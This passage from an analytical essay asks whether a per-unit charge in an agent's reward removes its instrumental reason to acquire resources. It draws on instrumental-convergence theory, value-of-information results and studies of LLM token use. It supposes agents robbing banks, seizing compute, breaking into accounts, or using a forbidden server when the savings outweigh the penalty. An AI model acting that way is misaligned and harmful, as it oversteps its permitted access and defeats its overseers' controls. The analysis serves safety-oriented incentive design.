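# Whether a per-unit resource charge removes an agent's reason to acquire resources

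## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, chooses actions to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent can often collect more reward by first acquiring resources, such as computing time, money, energy or calls to outside tools. A resource here is anything countable that widens or improves what the agent can do. A designer who wants the agent to acquire less can impose a per-unit charge, or linear charge, which subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward for every unit the agent acquires, holds or uses.

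Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for solving a programming task and 0 for failing, and is charged c for each unit of compute. It can answer at once, with a 60% chance of being right, or acquire ten units of compute, run some tests and then answer with a 90% chance. Before the charge, the compute adds 0.3 to the expected reward, whatever the value of c. If c is 0.01, the charge for ten units is 0.1 and the agent does best to acquire them. If c is 0.05, the charge is 0.5 and the agent does best to answer at once.

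Researchers on metareasoning, the study of how much an agent should think before it acts, have worked with charges of this kind since the early 1990s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their standard rule, in which the value of a computation is the resulting improvement in the decision minus the charge for computing, and the agent stops when no computation has positive value. *Selecting Computations* (2012) shows that if an optimal agent is charged c per computation, the average number it performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain from learning everything relevant before it chose. A higher charge lowers this limit but does not reduce it to zero. In the programming case, perfect information could add at most 0.4, so the limit is 40 units at a charge of 0.01 and 8 units at 0.05.

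### Reward, policy and value

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. In the programming case, a state would record the code so far, the test results and the stock of compute. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps counts for about 0.37 now. A policy's value at a state is the average total of discounted rewards it yields starting from there, and the optimal value is the highest that any policy reaches. The best-known theorems on power-seeking, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), use these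 definitions. A policy is optimal in such theorems only if no other policy does better, and few trained systems meet that standard.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent's final goals as the ends it values for their own sakes. A thing has instrumental value when it helps the agent reach those ends. Compute has only instrumental value for the programming agent, because the reward function rewards only solved tasks. Its value depends entirely on how it changes the agent's chance of solving them.

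The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the early case that resources have instrumental value whatever an agent's final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has reason to get both. It also has reason to break into computers and rob banks to get them, since nothing in its utility function counts against doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that some intermediate goals raise the chances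 of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Omohundro and Bostrom both leave room for a charge to work. Omohundro describes his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and a price on resources is an explicit counterweight. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal is merely to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit, because it could always check once more that the 32 paperclips exist and meet the specification. But he adds the condition that acquisition has no relevant cost to the agent, and he grants that the benefit of each further check falls steeply. Any fixed positive charge per check would therefore eventually exceed the value of the next check, and the agent would stop checking, though possibly only after many checks.

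A charge of c per unit in the reward also differs from an ordinary cost because it does not fall as technology improves. If the count is accurate, the billionth unit lowers the reward by as much as the first. This difference matters for Bostrom's larger argument because he expects the cost of gathering resources in space to fall radically as technology matures. In his account, one self-reproducing probe could start an expansion that then sustains itself.

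### Purchase, holding and use

In the one-shot programming case the charged objective is task reward minus c times the quantity of compute. For an agent that acts over many steps it becomes

E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − c·qₜ) ],

where rₜ is the task reward at step t, qₜ is the quantity that the charge applies to at that step, and E stands for the average over whatever chance events the environment contains. Everything then hangs on what qₜ counts, and there are at least three candidates.

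A charge on purchase applies once to each unit the agent acquires at step t, and keeping the units afterward adds no further charge. An agent that starts with a hundred units is not charged for them and gains nothing by giving them up.

A charge on holding counts the stock at step t, so the agent pays again at every step. One unit that it keeps for ever costs c/(1 − γ) in total, which at γ = 0.99 comes to a hundred times the purchase charge. Under this rule idle stock is a liability, and the agent does well to get rid of it when it can do so cheaply. Bostrom has a biological example of the same logic. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain, for which it no longer has much need. (He compares it to academics who get tenure.)

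With a charge on use, qₜ is the number of units the agent consumes at step t. Idle units incur no charge, so the agent can build up a stock of any size without penalty. Charges on use are common because use is the easiest thing to measure. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), which treats search algorithms as decision processes, charges for each computation in proportion to the time it takes. *MAGE* (2026) trains language-model agents with a charge on the length of their responses. A win earns 10 and a loss −10, and the length penalty is zero up to half the maximum length, then rises linearly to 1 at the maximum. If these terms are added, a response at full length loses 1, while turning a loss into a win gains 20. Extra text would therefore raise the expected reward if it increased the chance of winning rather than losing by more than five percentage points. The penalty can discourage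 padding, but it gives the agent little reason to shorten responses where length helps.

Designers can easily leave unclear which of the three they mean by "charging for resources," and that causes problems. A charge on use would do almost nothing to address the worry that an agent will hoard compute, though a designer concerned with waste might not care about hoarding.

### One question or three?

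"Does the charge remove the reason to acquire resources?" runs together three questions, which have different answers.

One concerns usefulness. Let G(q) be the best expected task reward that the agent can reach with q units. What the units add to task reward, G(q) − G(0), is their gross instrumental value. The charge c appears nowhere in this expression. In the programming case the gross value of ten units is 0.3 at every price, and a charge of a million would leave it at 0.3. So the answer is no: a charge on a resource does not make the resource useless. (A designer could make it useless by other means, for example by setting a task on which tests do not help.)

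Acquiring nothing is optimal for the agent when no positive quantity q has a positive net value, G(q) − G(0) − c·q, so the answer depends on c. There is often a threshold charge, the smallest c at which acquiring nothing is optimal. Below it, the agent still acquires something. The distinction between gross and net value has a precedent in work on computation. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) separates a policy's "object value", which excludes computing costs, from its comprehensive value, which subtracts them, and notes that including the costs never raises a policy's value.

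The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related distinction in the debate about AI risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims: "Goal Realization", that certain things would raise the chances of success for many goals, and "Goal Pursuit", that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A charged agent is about the simplest case of this, because it has one thing to gain and one thing to lose. The charge affects only the step from "this would help" to "the agent will go and get it". Thorstad also stresses that even agents that do pursue money or power might pursue only a little of it. Similarly,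 a charge too small to bring acquisition to zero may still reduce it a great deal.

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues give it a precise form: in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. A charge could remove the incentive to acquire resources under one reward function but not under another. For the programming agent with c at 0.05, when the task is worth 1, the ten units bring in 0.3 and incur a charge of 0.5, so the agent declines them. When the task is worth 100, they bring in 30 and the charge is still 0.5. If the stakes have no upper limit, no fixed charge stops acquisition for every goal. If they do, a large enough charge stops it for all of them. Tarsney places all utilities between 0 and 1, and on that scale a total charge above 1 would exceed any possible gain. A verdict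 about "most goals" under a charge therefore needs to specify which goals are counted, on what scale, and whether the charge applies to each of them.

### Free options and the proviso that a charge removes

Much of the intuition that resources are good for almost any goal comes from one small result. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state it with care. Let Π₁ be the set of policies open to the agent without some resource and Π₂ the set open to it with the resource, and suppose that Π₂ contains everything in Π₁. Then

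best value in Π₂ ≥ best value in Π₁,

provided that the old options keep their values and remain available without additional cost. The proof takes a line. Whatever the agent could do before, it can still do, so in the worst case it ignores the new options and ends up where it was. The environment and the objective have to stay the same throughout, and the inequality need not be strict, because the new options may be no better than the old ones.

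Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use the same idea in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They argue that resources are never detrimental because they can only add freedom of action, so an agent will take them unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. Tarsney applies the idea to information. An agent that learns something for free can always act as if it had not learned it. This is the core of the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

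If the agent is charged c for each unit it buys, buying n units lowers the value of every policy it already had from V to V − c·n, whatever it does afterwards. In the programming case with c at 0.05, an agent that has bought ten units can still answer at once, but doing so now yields 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Running the tests yields 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is the best it can do after the purchase and less than the 0.6 it could get without buying. The proof fails at the fallback step, because ignoring the new options no longer puts the agent back where it was. A charge on holding units breaks the same step for as long as the agent keeps them.

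A charge on using the resource does not break the proviso. With ten idle units in stock, the agent can still answer at once for the full 0.6, since it pays only if it runs the tests. Acquiring units still expands its options for free, so the result holds. The proviso fails exactly when the agent is charged for having the resource.

Holding permission to buy is also free. An agent that may buy compute at 0.05 a unit, but doesn't have to, has a best value of 0.6, the same as an agent without that permission. On a harder task, the permission might be worth a lot. A charge on purchases therefore gives an agent a reason to buy less, but no reason to give up its access to the seller.

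Critics have complained that the free-options result is close to empty. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Gallow's remark that "cost-free" abilities are never a disadvantage simply because of what the word means. The complaint is fair for agents who face no charge, but Tarsney has a good reply: we can also learn something from the result about what costs agents would accept. He compares situations by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one situation offers all of another's lotteries and more, an agent gains from the difference under some goals but not others. If it extends the other's lotteries in every direction, an agent gains under almost every goal and will then accept a small enough cost or risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute extend an agent's lotteries in every direction, but admits that this "involves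 quite a bit of idealization".

If a resource doesn't help an agent achieve its goal, any positive charge on buying or holding it, however small, will deter an agent that might otherwise have acquired it out of indifference. If the resource does help, a small enough charge won't change whether the agent acquires it, so the designer has to know roughly how large the gain is before setting c.

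## How much an agent still acquires when resources raise its odds of success

The gain depends on how many units the agent buys. Let W(n) be the best expected task reward it can reach with n units (written G(q) above), and suppose it buys all its units before starting the task, at c each. It then chooses the n that maximizes W(n) − cn. W counts only task reward, not any later charges a unit might save the agent.

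### The threshold charge

Buying nothing is optimal if W(n) − cn ≤ W(0) for every n above zero. Rearranged, the condition is c ≥ [W(n) − W(0)]/n. The charge has to satisfy it for every possible purchase, so the threshold charge is

c* = the largest value of [W(n) − W(0)]/n over all n > 0.

The fraction is the average gain per unit. For the programming agent, which could buy ten units or none, the threshold charge c* is 0.3/10 = 0.03. On a graph of W, c* is the slope of the steepest line from the point at n = 0 to any other point on the curve.

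The formula for the threshold charge c* is simpler when returns diminish, meaning that each unit adds no more than the one before it. The average gain over n units then can't exceed the gain from the first unit, so c* = W(1) − W(0). If the agent can buy fractions of a unit, c* is the slope of W at zero. In either case, a designer needs to know only the marginal value of the first unit to tell which charges stop acquisition.

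Some reward curves have no threshold charge above which the agent buys nothing. If W(n) = √n and the resource is perfectly divisible, the slope at zero is infinite, so the agent buys 1/(4c²) units at any charge c. This is rarely a practical worry, because at c = 10 the agent buys only 1/400 of a unit. If it has to buy whole units, any charge of 1 or more stops it.

### Why a higher charge never raises demand

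It may seem obvious that an agent buys less when it pays more, but W can have jumps and flat stretches, so the claim needs a proof. Take two charges, with c₂ larger than c₁, and let n₁ and n₂ be optimal quantities at each. Since n₁ is optimal at c₁ and n₂ at c₂,

W(n₁) − c₁n₁ ≥ W(n₂) − c₁n₂
W(n₂) − c₂n₂ ≥ W(n₁) − c₂n₁.

Adding the two lines cancels every W and leaves (c₂ − c₁)(n₁ − n₂) ≥ 0. The first bracket is positive, so n₂ can't be larger than n₁. Economists use the same argument for firms. The University of Wisconsin's *Lecture 1* derives the "Law of Supply" from it, and a follow-up University of Wisconsin lecture adds the corollary that a firm never uses more of an input when its price rises. The firms in these lectures have a fixed technology and no influence over prices. Likewise, the proof covers an agent only if W stays the same when the charge changes and the agent can't alter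 c.

The proof allows n₂ to equal n₁, so a higher charge may leave demand unchanged. It also does not establish how fast demand falls, which depends entirely on the shape of W.

Only the ratio of reward to charge affects the choice. If the designer multiplies both W and c by 100, the net reward of every option is also multiplied by 100, so the best option stays the same. Adding a constant reward, such as one for turning up, doesn't change how much the agent buys.

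### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each unit pays for one attempt at a task, that each attempt succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and that one success is enough. The agent fails only if every attempt fails, so its chance of success after n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If success is worth V, this is the curve

W(n) = V(1 − e^(−kn)), with k = −ln(1 − p).

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the pattern on 128 mathematics problems that a family of language models had attempted many times. On each individual problem, the chance of failing every attempt shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.

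One more unit adds kVe^(−kn). The agent buys until this marginal value has fallen to c, which gives

n* = (1/k) ln(kV/c) if kV > c, and n* = 0 otherwise.

With k = 0.5, which corresponds to a 39% chance of success per attempt, and V = 1, the agent buys about 7.8 units at a charge of 0.01, 3.2 units at 0.1 and none at 0.5. If the task is worth 100, it buys 12.4 units at 0.1. (An agent restricted to whole attempts buys 8, 3, 0 and 12, and its threshold charge when V = 1 is 0.39 instead of 0.5.)

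Demand depends on the logarithm of the charge, so a tenfold increase in the charge cuts the agent's purchases by a fixed number of units, about 4.6 here, however many it was buying before. At the optimum, the agent accepts a c/(kV) chance of failure, which is 2% at a charge of 0.01 and 20% at 0.1.

Attempts on a mixed batch of tasks behave differently. Suppose the agent can't tell how hard a task is, and the chance of success per attempt is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values of p gives W(n) = Vn/(1 + n). The marginal value is V/(1 + n)², so

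n* = √(V/c) − 1 if V > c, and n* = 0 otherwise.

| Reward V | Charge c | Units bought, known difficulty (k = 0.5) | Chance of success | Units bought, unknown difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 7.8 | 98% | 9.0 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 80% | 2.2 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 12.4 | 99.8% | 30.6 | 97% |

When the stakes rise from 1 to 100 at a charge of 0.1 per unit, an agent that knows a task's difficulty buys about nine more units, while an agent without that knowledge buys about fourteen times as many as before. The difference comes from the hardest tasks. After thirty failures, the uninformed agent is probably facing one of them, and further attempts still have some value.

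Schaeffer and colleagues found this slower pattern when they averaged over problems. The gap between the success rate and 100% shrank roughly as n^(−b), where b is smaller when more of the problems in the batch are nearly impossible. If the reward curve has this form, demand at low charges grows in proportion to (V/c)^(1/(1+b)). At those charges, a hundredfold rise in the stakes multiplies demand by about 10 if b = 1, the case in the table, and by about 22 if b = 0.5.

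These figures all assume that the agent pays for its attempts in advance. If it can instead check each attempt before paying for the next, and it knows p, then every attempt gives it the same chance p of winning V for the same charge c. The agent therefore keeps trying until it succeeds if pV exceeds c, and never starts if pV is less than c. With p = 0.39 and V = 1, it makes about 2.5 attempts on average whether the charge is 0.01 or 0.38, so raising the charge between those values lowers the agent's reward without changing its behaviour.

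### Returns that do not diminish

Under constant returns, every unit adds the same amount v, and the net reward from n units is (v − c)n plus a constant. The agent acquires nothing if the charge c is above v and everything it can get if c is below v, so no charge makes it choose a moderate amount. An agent that earns a fixed reward for each paperclip, and needs one unit of steel for each, faces these returns until it runs out of steel. A charge just under the reward per clip leaves it almost no net reward per clip but doesn't reduce its demand for steel.

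Other tasks need many units at once. Suppose a task is worth V with N units or more and nothing with fewer. At a charge of c per unit, the agent buys N units if V exceeds cN, so the threshold charge is V/N. If the task is worth 1 and needs twenty units, the agent buys twenty at a charge of 0.04 and none at 0.06. The definition of c* has to cover every quantity because the first unit alone has no value, and a designer who considered only that unit would conclude that any charge, however small, is enough.

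Language models show something close to this pattern when they reason at length. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the limit on how many tokens, or fragments of text, a small mathematics model could produce. On hard competition problems, accuracy was near zero under a tight limit, rose quickly once the limit passed some minimum length, and then levelled off. They also sampled fifty answers to each problem in one hard set and grouped the answers by length. Accuracy followed the same three stages across these groups, though this is weaker evidence because longer answers may differ from shorter ones in other ways.

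To model the pattern, they set the value of t tokens to zero up to a minimum τ and to

φ(t) = α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ))

from there on, where α is the slope just past the minimum and β controls how quickly returns fade. At a price of λ per token, the best positive length is one at which the slope of φ equals λ. But the agent also has to pay for the τ tokens that bring in nothing, so Wan and colleagues add a solvency test, φ(t) > λt. A task that fails the test gets no tokens, an outcome they call "rational abandonment".

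A length t passes the solvency test exactly when its average value φ(t)/t is above the charge λ, so the test is another form of the threshold charge. With τ = 4, β = 0.5 and t in thousands of tokens, the largest average value is about 0.13α, at around 5,500 tokens. The agent acquires the full 5,500 tokens when the charge is just below that value and none when it is just above. Wan and colleagues say hard tasks drop out once the charge exceeds α, but under their own test this task drops out at about an eighth of α. A longer unproductive stretch lowers the charge at which the agent gives up, however steep the gains beyond it.

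### Marginal value as a shadow price

In Wan and colleagues' set-up, the system divides a fixed supply of tokens among many questions, and nobody imposes a charge. Here λ is the shadow price of the supply, meaning how much total value would rise with one more token. *CLAUSE* (2025) interprets λ the same way for agents that answer questions from a graph of linked facts, under budgets for graph links, delay and tokens. It trains them on accuracy minus λ times the amount used, and shows that under standard conditions the best λ equals the accuracy that one more unit of budget would add.

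For an agent with diminishing returns, a charge and a budget can lead to the same level of resource use. If an agent with k = 0.5 and V = 1 has 3.2 free units, the marginal value of more resources is about 0.1 per unit. If it instead faces a charge of 0.1 per unit with no limit on supply, it buys 3.2 units. A designer can therefore run the agent under a budget, measure the marginal value of more resources, and use that value as the charge that would keep the agent at the same level.

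The equivalence can fail when tasks need many units at once. Suppose one task needs ten units and is worth 10, and another needs fifteen and is worth 12. With a budget of fifteen units, the best choice is the second task, but no price leads the agent to choose it alone. The first task yields more per unit, so any price low enough to make the second worth doing also makes the first worth doing, and the two together need twenty-five units. Wan and colleagues assert that some price always makes demand equal supply exactly, but they overlook the sudden drops in demand that their solvency test creates. With thousands of small questions, the mismatch is likely to be slight.

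### A task that is finished once

Giving an agent a limited goal doesn't necessarily make a charge unnecessary. An agent that has to solve only one problem, once, may still have reasons to acquire resources after finding a solution. It may be unsure that the solution is right, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, and so benefit from further checks. If it is unsure that the solution will last, it also has a reason to make backups, because each spare copy lowers the chance that an accident will undo the work.

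A fixed charge eventually stops the agent from checking further, and the demand formulas give the stopping point. Suppose that each check or backup removes 39% of the remaining chance of failure, so that k = 0.5 again, and that the task is worth 1. At a charge of one millionth per check, the agent makes 26 checks. If the charge is a million times smaller, it makes 54. Even a negligible charge keeps the total small because the remaining chance of failure shrinks so fast.

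The doubt may shrink much more slowly, because some faults are nearly invisible to the agent's checks. If the agent doesn't know which kind of fault it has, it is like the agent facing tasks of unknown difficulty. With W(n) = n/(1 + n), it buys 999 checks at a charge of one millionth and 999,999 at a charge of one trillionth. Correlated failures reduce the value of more copies. If one fire can destroy all the copies, further copies in the same building add almost nothing, so the agent stops early or puts a copy somewhere else.

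A designer can also calculate an upper limit on the agent's purchases without knowing how useful the resource is. If the task can never be worth more than V, the agent can't gain more than V − W(0) from any number of units, so it never buys more than (V − W(0))/c of them. At a charge of one millionth per unit and a maximum reward of 1, the agent buys at most a million units for the task over its lifetime. It usually buys far fewer than the limit allows. The bound on the number of computations in *Selecting Computations*, mentioned earlier, follows from the same reasoning.

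An open-ended goal has no such limit. If the reward keeps growing with every extra unit, there is no V to put in the formula.

### Paying for information

A check is a purchase of information, and Good's theorem is the standard result on what information is worth. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives a short proof. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, compares an agent that chooses an act now with one that first sees the result of an experiment. For each act a and result e, let u(a, e) be the probability of e multiplied by the expected utility of a given e. The agent that chooses now gets

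max over a of Σₑ u(a, e),

because it has to pick one act for all the results. The agent that waits gets

Σₑ max over a of u(a, e),

because it can pick the best act for each result separately. The second quantity is never smaller, since the informed agent could always pick the same act every time. The two are equal when one act is best whatever the result.

Good attached a condition to the theorem, justifying the observation "provided that the cost is negligible" (quoted in Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Torsell traces versions of the argument back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to Hosiasson in 1931. If the experiment costs c, the agent should run it only if the difference between the two quantities exceeds c. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the usual view as a trade-off between the quality of a choice and the cost of making it.

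Suppose an agent has two software patches, exactly one of which works, and thinks patch A is 60% likely to be the working one. If it submits A at once, its chance of success is 0.6. A test that identifies the working patch 80% of the time raises that chance to 0.8, because the agent does best to submit whichever patch the test indicates. The test is therefore worth 0.2, and the agent buys it at any charge below 0.2.

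A single weaker test, right 60% of the time, is worth nothing. If it indicates A, the agent submits A, as it would have without the test. If it indicates B, the odds become even, and switching gains nothing. With two such tests, the agent should switch when both indicate B, which raises its overall chance of success from 0.6 to 0.648, an average gain of 0.024 per test. Larger batches have a lower average gain, so 0.024 is the threshold charge for tests acquired together in advance. If the agent can see the first result before deciding on the second test, it often avoids the second charge, and the plan is worthwhile at any charge below about 0.032.

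Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that small amounts of information are often worthless. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains that this is because a weak signal won't change what an agent does unless the agent was already undecided between two acts. *The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) studies an agent that observes a noisy quantity for as long as it is willing to pay. As the price rises, the agent's demand falls for a while and then drops suddenly to zero. Information is therefore often like the task that needs twenty units at once, and a designer who prices it by the value of the first observation will set the charge too low.

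At low prices, demand for information grows logarithmically as the price falls, as it did for repeated attempts of known difficulty. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, proved that for large n the gap in value between perfect information and n independent observations shrinks roughly in proportion to ρⁿ/√n, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for better observations. Demand is then close to ln(p)/ln(ρ) when the price p is small. With ρ = 0.8, cutting the price to a tenth adds about ten observations. The proof assumes finitely many possible states of the world, so it doesn't cover tasks whose difficulty could lie anywhere on a continuous scale up to impossible. This is why unknown difficulty can produce the much larger demand in the table.

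The formula also implies that, at a low enough price, an agent with worse observations buys more of them, because it needs more to reach the same confidence. Giving an agent poorer sensors to make information less attractive could therefore lead it to take more measurements, unless the charge is so high that it buys none.

Factors other than a charge can also make an agent refuse information. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions, which include that the agent's acts don't influence the state of the world it is uncertain about, and that it will later carry out its plans as it now expects to. The theorem can fail in games, where other players may respond to what the agent has learned. Skyrms adds that the experiment mustn't spoil anything, and gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is by lighting it. Similarly,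 a test run can overwrite the only copy of a database.

### When the charge is high enough to stop everything

To end acquisition altogether, a designer has to set c at or above the threshold charge of every task the agent might face. At that level the agent also acquires nothing for the tasks its users want done. It does badly at tasks it can partly manage without resources, so the programming agent goes back to being right 60% of the time. The agent doesn't attempt a task at all if W(0) is zero, as it is when every attempt uses a unit.

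The agent first stops acquiring resources for the tasks with the lowest gain per unit, which include many of the hard ones. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, abandoning hard questions helped because the system spent the saved tokens on questions it could solve. When tokens were scarce, their method reached up to three times the accuracy of an equal split. A charge in the reward doesn't redirect tokens to other tasks in this way. If the agent declines to acquire tokens for a hard theorem, those tokens go unused and its user gets no proof.

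The dilemma is less severe for a designer who only wants to prevent very large acquisitions. If no task can be worth more than 1, a charge of 0.001 per unit rules out any acquisition above a thousand units. An agent that needs twenty tool calls to book a trip is charged only 0.02, while a plan to seize a million units of compute would incur a charge of 1,000 for a gain of at most 1. A linear charge can therefore deter the dangerous acquisition without preventing the modest one, and the designer doesn't need to know W to set it. This depends on the cap, however. If the agent can earn a further reward of 1 for each additional task, the reward from spreading a million units over enough tasks may exceed the charge.

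The size of a mid-range acquisition is also a poor guide to its harm. Five hundred units for a long data analysis incur the same charge as five hundred units for breaking into a colleague's account. If the break-in adds more to task reward, deterring it takes a higher charge, and any charge high enough to do so also stops the analysis. A rising charge first deters the acquisitions that add the least reward per unit, and harm affects that order only if it already lowers the task reward.

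Raising the reward for tasks that need many resources doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a proof search needs 5,000 units and has a reward of 1. At a charge of 0.001 per unit, the agent declines it, because the total charge would be 5. If the designer raises the reward to 10, the agent accepts it, but the upper limit on what it might acquire for that task rises from 1,000 units to 10,000. Only the ratio of the reward V to the charge c matters, so multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the charge by ten.

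## Resources that lower later charges

A per-unit charge can itself give an agent a reason to acquire resources. When an agent works through many tasks, a resource that reduces the number of charged units needed for later tasks lowers its later charges, even if the resource adds nothing to its task reward.

Suppose a coding agent does one task per step and pays c for each unit of compute, which it buys and uses up at once. Before its next task, it can spend k extra units writing a program that handles the routine part of the work. Every later task then takes s fewer units, with results as good as before. The discounted total of the savings is sγ/(1−γ) units, so the agent's net gain from writing the program is

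c[sγ/(1−γ) − k].

The charge only multiplies the bracket, so it affects the size of the gain but not its sign. With k = 1000 and s = 50, the later savings are worth 4,950 units at γ = 0.99, and the agent gains 3,950c. At γ = 0.9, they are worth only 450 units, and the agent loses 550c. With no charge, the agent has no reason to prefer either course. At γ = 0.99, even a charge of one millionth per unit makes writing the program optimal, and a higher charge increases the gain.

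Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, explains that a discount factor of γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance that the agent never reaches the next step. On that reading, γ/(1−γ) is the expected number of later tasks, which is 99 at γ = 0.99 and 9 at γ = 0.9. The program is worth acquiring if this number exceeds k/s, which businesses call the payback period and which is 20 tasks here.

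This is consistent with the proof that a higher charge never raises demand. For an agent that acts over many steps, the proof applies to the discounted total of charged units, which the charge reduces from 9,900 without the program to 5,950 with it. But the agent buys the 1,000 extra units at the start, and its running total stays above that of an agent without the program until the twentieth later task. A designer who looked only at the first few tasks would find that the charge had increased acquisition.

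The size of the gain matters when writing the program also carries a penalty. Suppose the program requires a server the agent is not supposed to use, and the designer subtracts 5 from the reward for breaking this rule. At c = 0.001 the program saves the agent 3.95, so the agent obeys the rule. At c = 0.002 the program saves 7.90, so the agent breaks it. A designer who doubles the charge to make the agent more frugal would also have to raise the penalty to keep the agent off the server.

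### Payback in language-model agents

*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition to agents that repeatedly handle similar requests. If turning a procedure into reusable programs takes k tokens, and each run then takes m tokens instead of m₀, the conversion saves tokens over N runs when N(m₀ − m) > k, whatever the price per token. Their system records one ordinary run, converts it into programs, and reuses them when the request returns. On 87 tasks, the later runs took 81% fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, at about the same quality.

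With Opus 4.8, one reuse saved at least as many tokens as the conversion used, but it took about 1.5 reuses to recover the conversion's dollar cost. The conversion cost $116 across all the tasks, and each round of reuse saved $79. The token and dollar results can differ because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. The charge c cancels only if the units used and the units saved carry the same charge. An agent that expected to repeat these tasks exactly once would do the conversion under a flat charge per token, but not under a charge in dollars.

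Expected savings can also fail to appear. When Ni and colleagues had a model write the programs without first recording a run, converting and running once took 1.24 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary run, partly because the agent had to recover from programs that failed. *What Should a Skill Remember* (2026) reports that one method of shortening agents' written instructions raised token use in the work itself to 1.14 times the original level. An agent unsure of s should use the expected value of s, and c still cancels.

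### When the tasks themselves stop paying

The formula assumes that the agent will do the later tasks whatever they cost. Suppose instead that each task pays 1 and uses 100 units, or 50 with the program, and that the agent can decline any task. At γ = 0.99 the later tasks have these discounted totals:

| Charge c | Net reward from tasks without the program | Net reward with it, after paying for it | Value of the program |
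|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 49.5 | 69.25 | 19.75 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| 0.012 | 0 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| 0.018 | 0 | −8.1 | −8.1 |

Up to c = 0.01, the program's value is 3950c, as before. Above that charge, the agent would decline the tasks if it didn't have the program, so the program no longer saves it any charges on them. Its value is instead what the agent earns by doing those tasks with the program, minus the charge on the 1,000 units: 99(1 − 50c) − 1000c. This falls as c rises and reaches zero at about c = 0.0166. Each task done with the program still earns about 0.17 at that charge, but together the tasks earn only enough to cover the charge on the 1,000 units.

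The program therefore raises the threshold charge from 0.01 to 0.0166. A designer who calculated the threshold from how the agent does the tasks now might set c at 0.012 and expect the agent to buy nothing. Instead, the agent would buy 1,000 units at once and 50 for each task after that. Raising the charge later might not stop the agent, because once it has written the program, it no longer has to recover the charge for writing it and will keep doing tasks at any charge below 0.02.

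If the program does slightly worse work, c no longer cancels, even at low charges. Suppose each later task earns a reward of 0.82 with the program instead of 1. The agent gives up 17.8 in task reward over the later tasks, and the savings cover this only if c is above about 0.0045. Because each task now earns less, the program stops being worthwhile at about 0.0136. The agent writes the program only when c is between these two values, so a designer who raises c from 0.003 to 0.006 creates an incentive to invest.

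The figure of 0.82 comes from a real case. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave agents workloads of millions of similar items and far too few tokens to query a language model about each one. The agents had to build something cheaper, such as a small model or a program. On a task of judging whether products matched a shopper's search, Claude Opus 5 kept about 82% of the score it got when queried item by item, and spent $26 where querying every item would have cost an estimated $17,273. At that price per item, $26 pays for about 4,000 queries, so the investment repaid itself after roughly 4,000 of the 2.6 million items. (GPU time did not count toward the token budget, so part of the saving came from moving work to an unmetered substitute.)

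Many agents invested badly. In 31 of 60 runs, they scored lower than a fixed script that spent the same number of tokens on training a small model, and in eight runs they used up their tokens without producing the required output. An optimal agent makes every worthwhile investment, but these agents often failed to carry one out even when the task required it.

### One-off and recurring charges over long horizons

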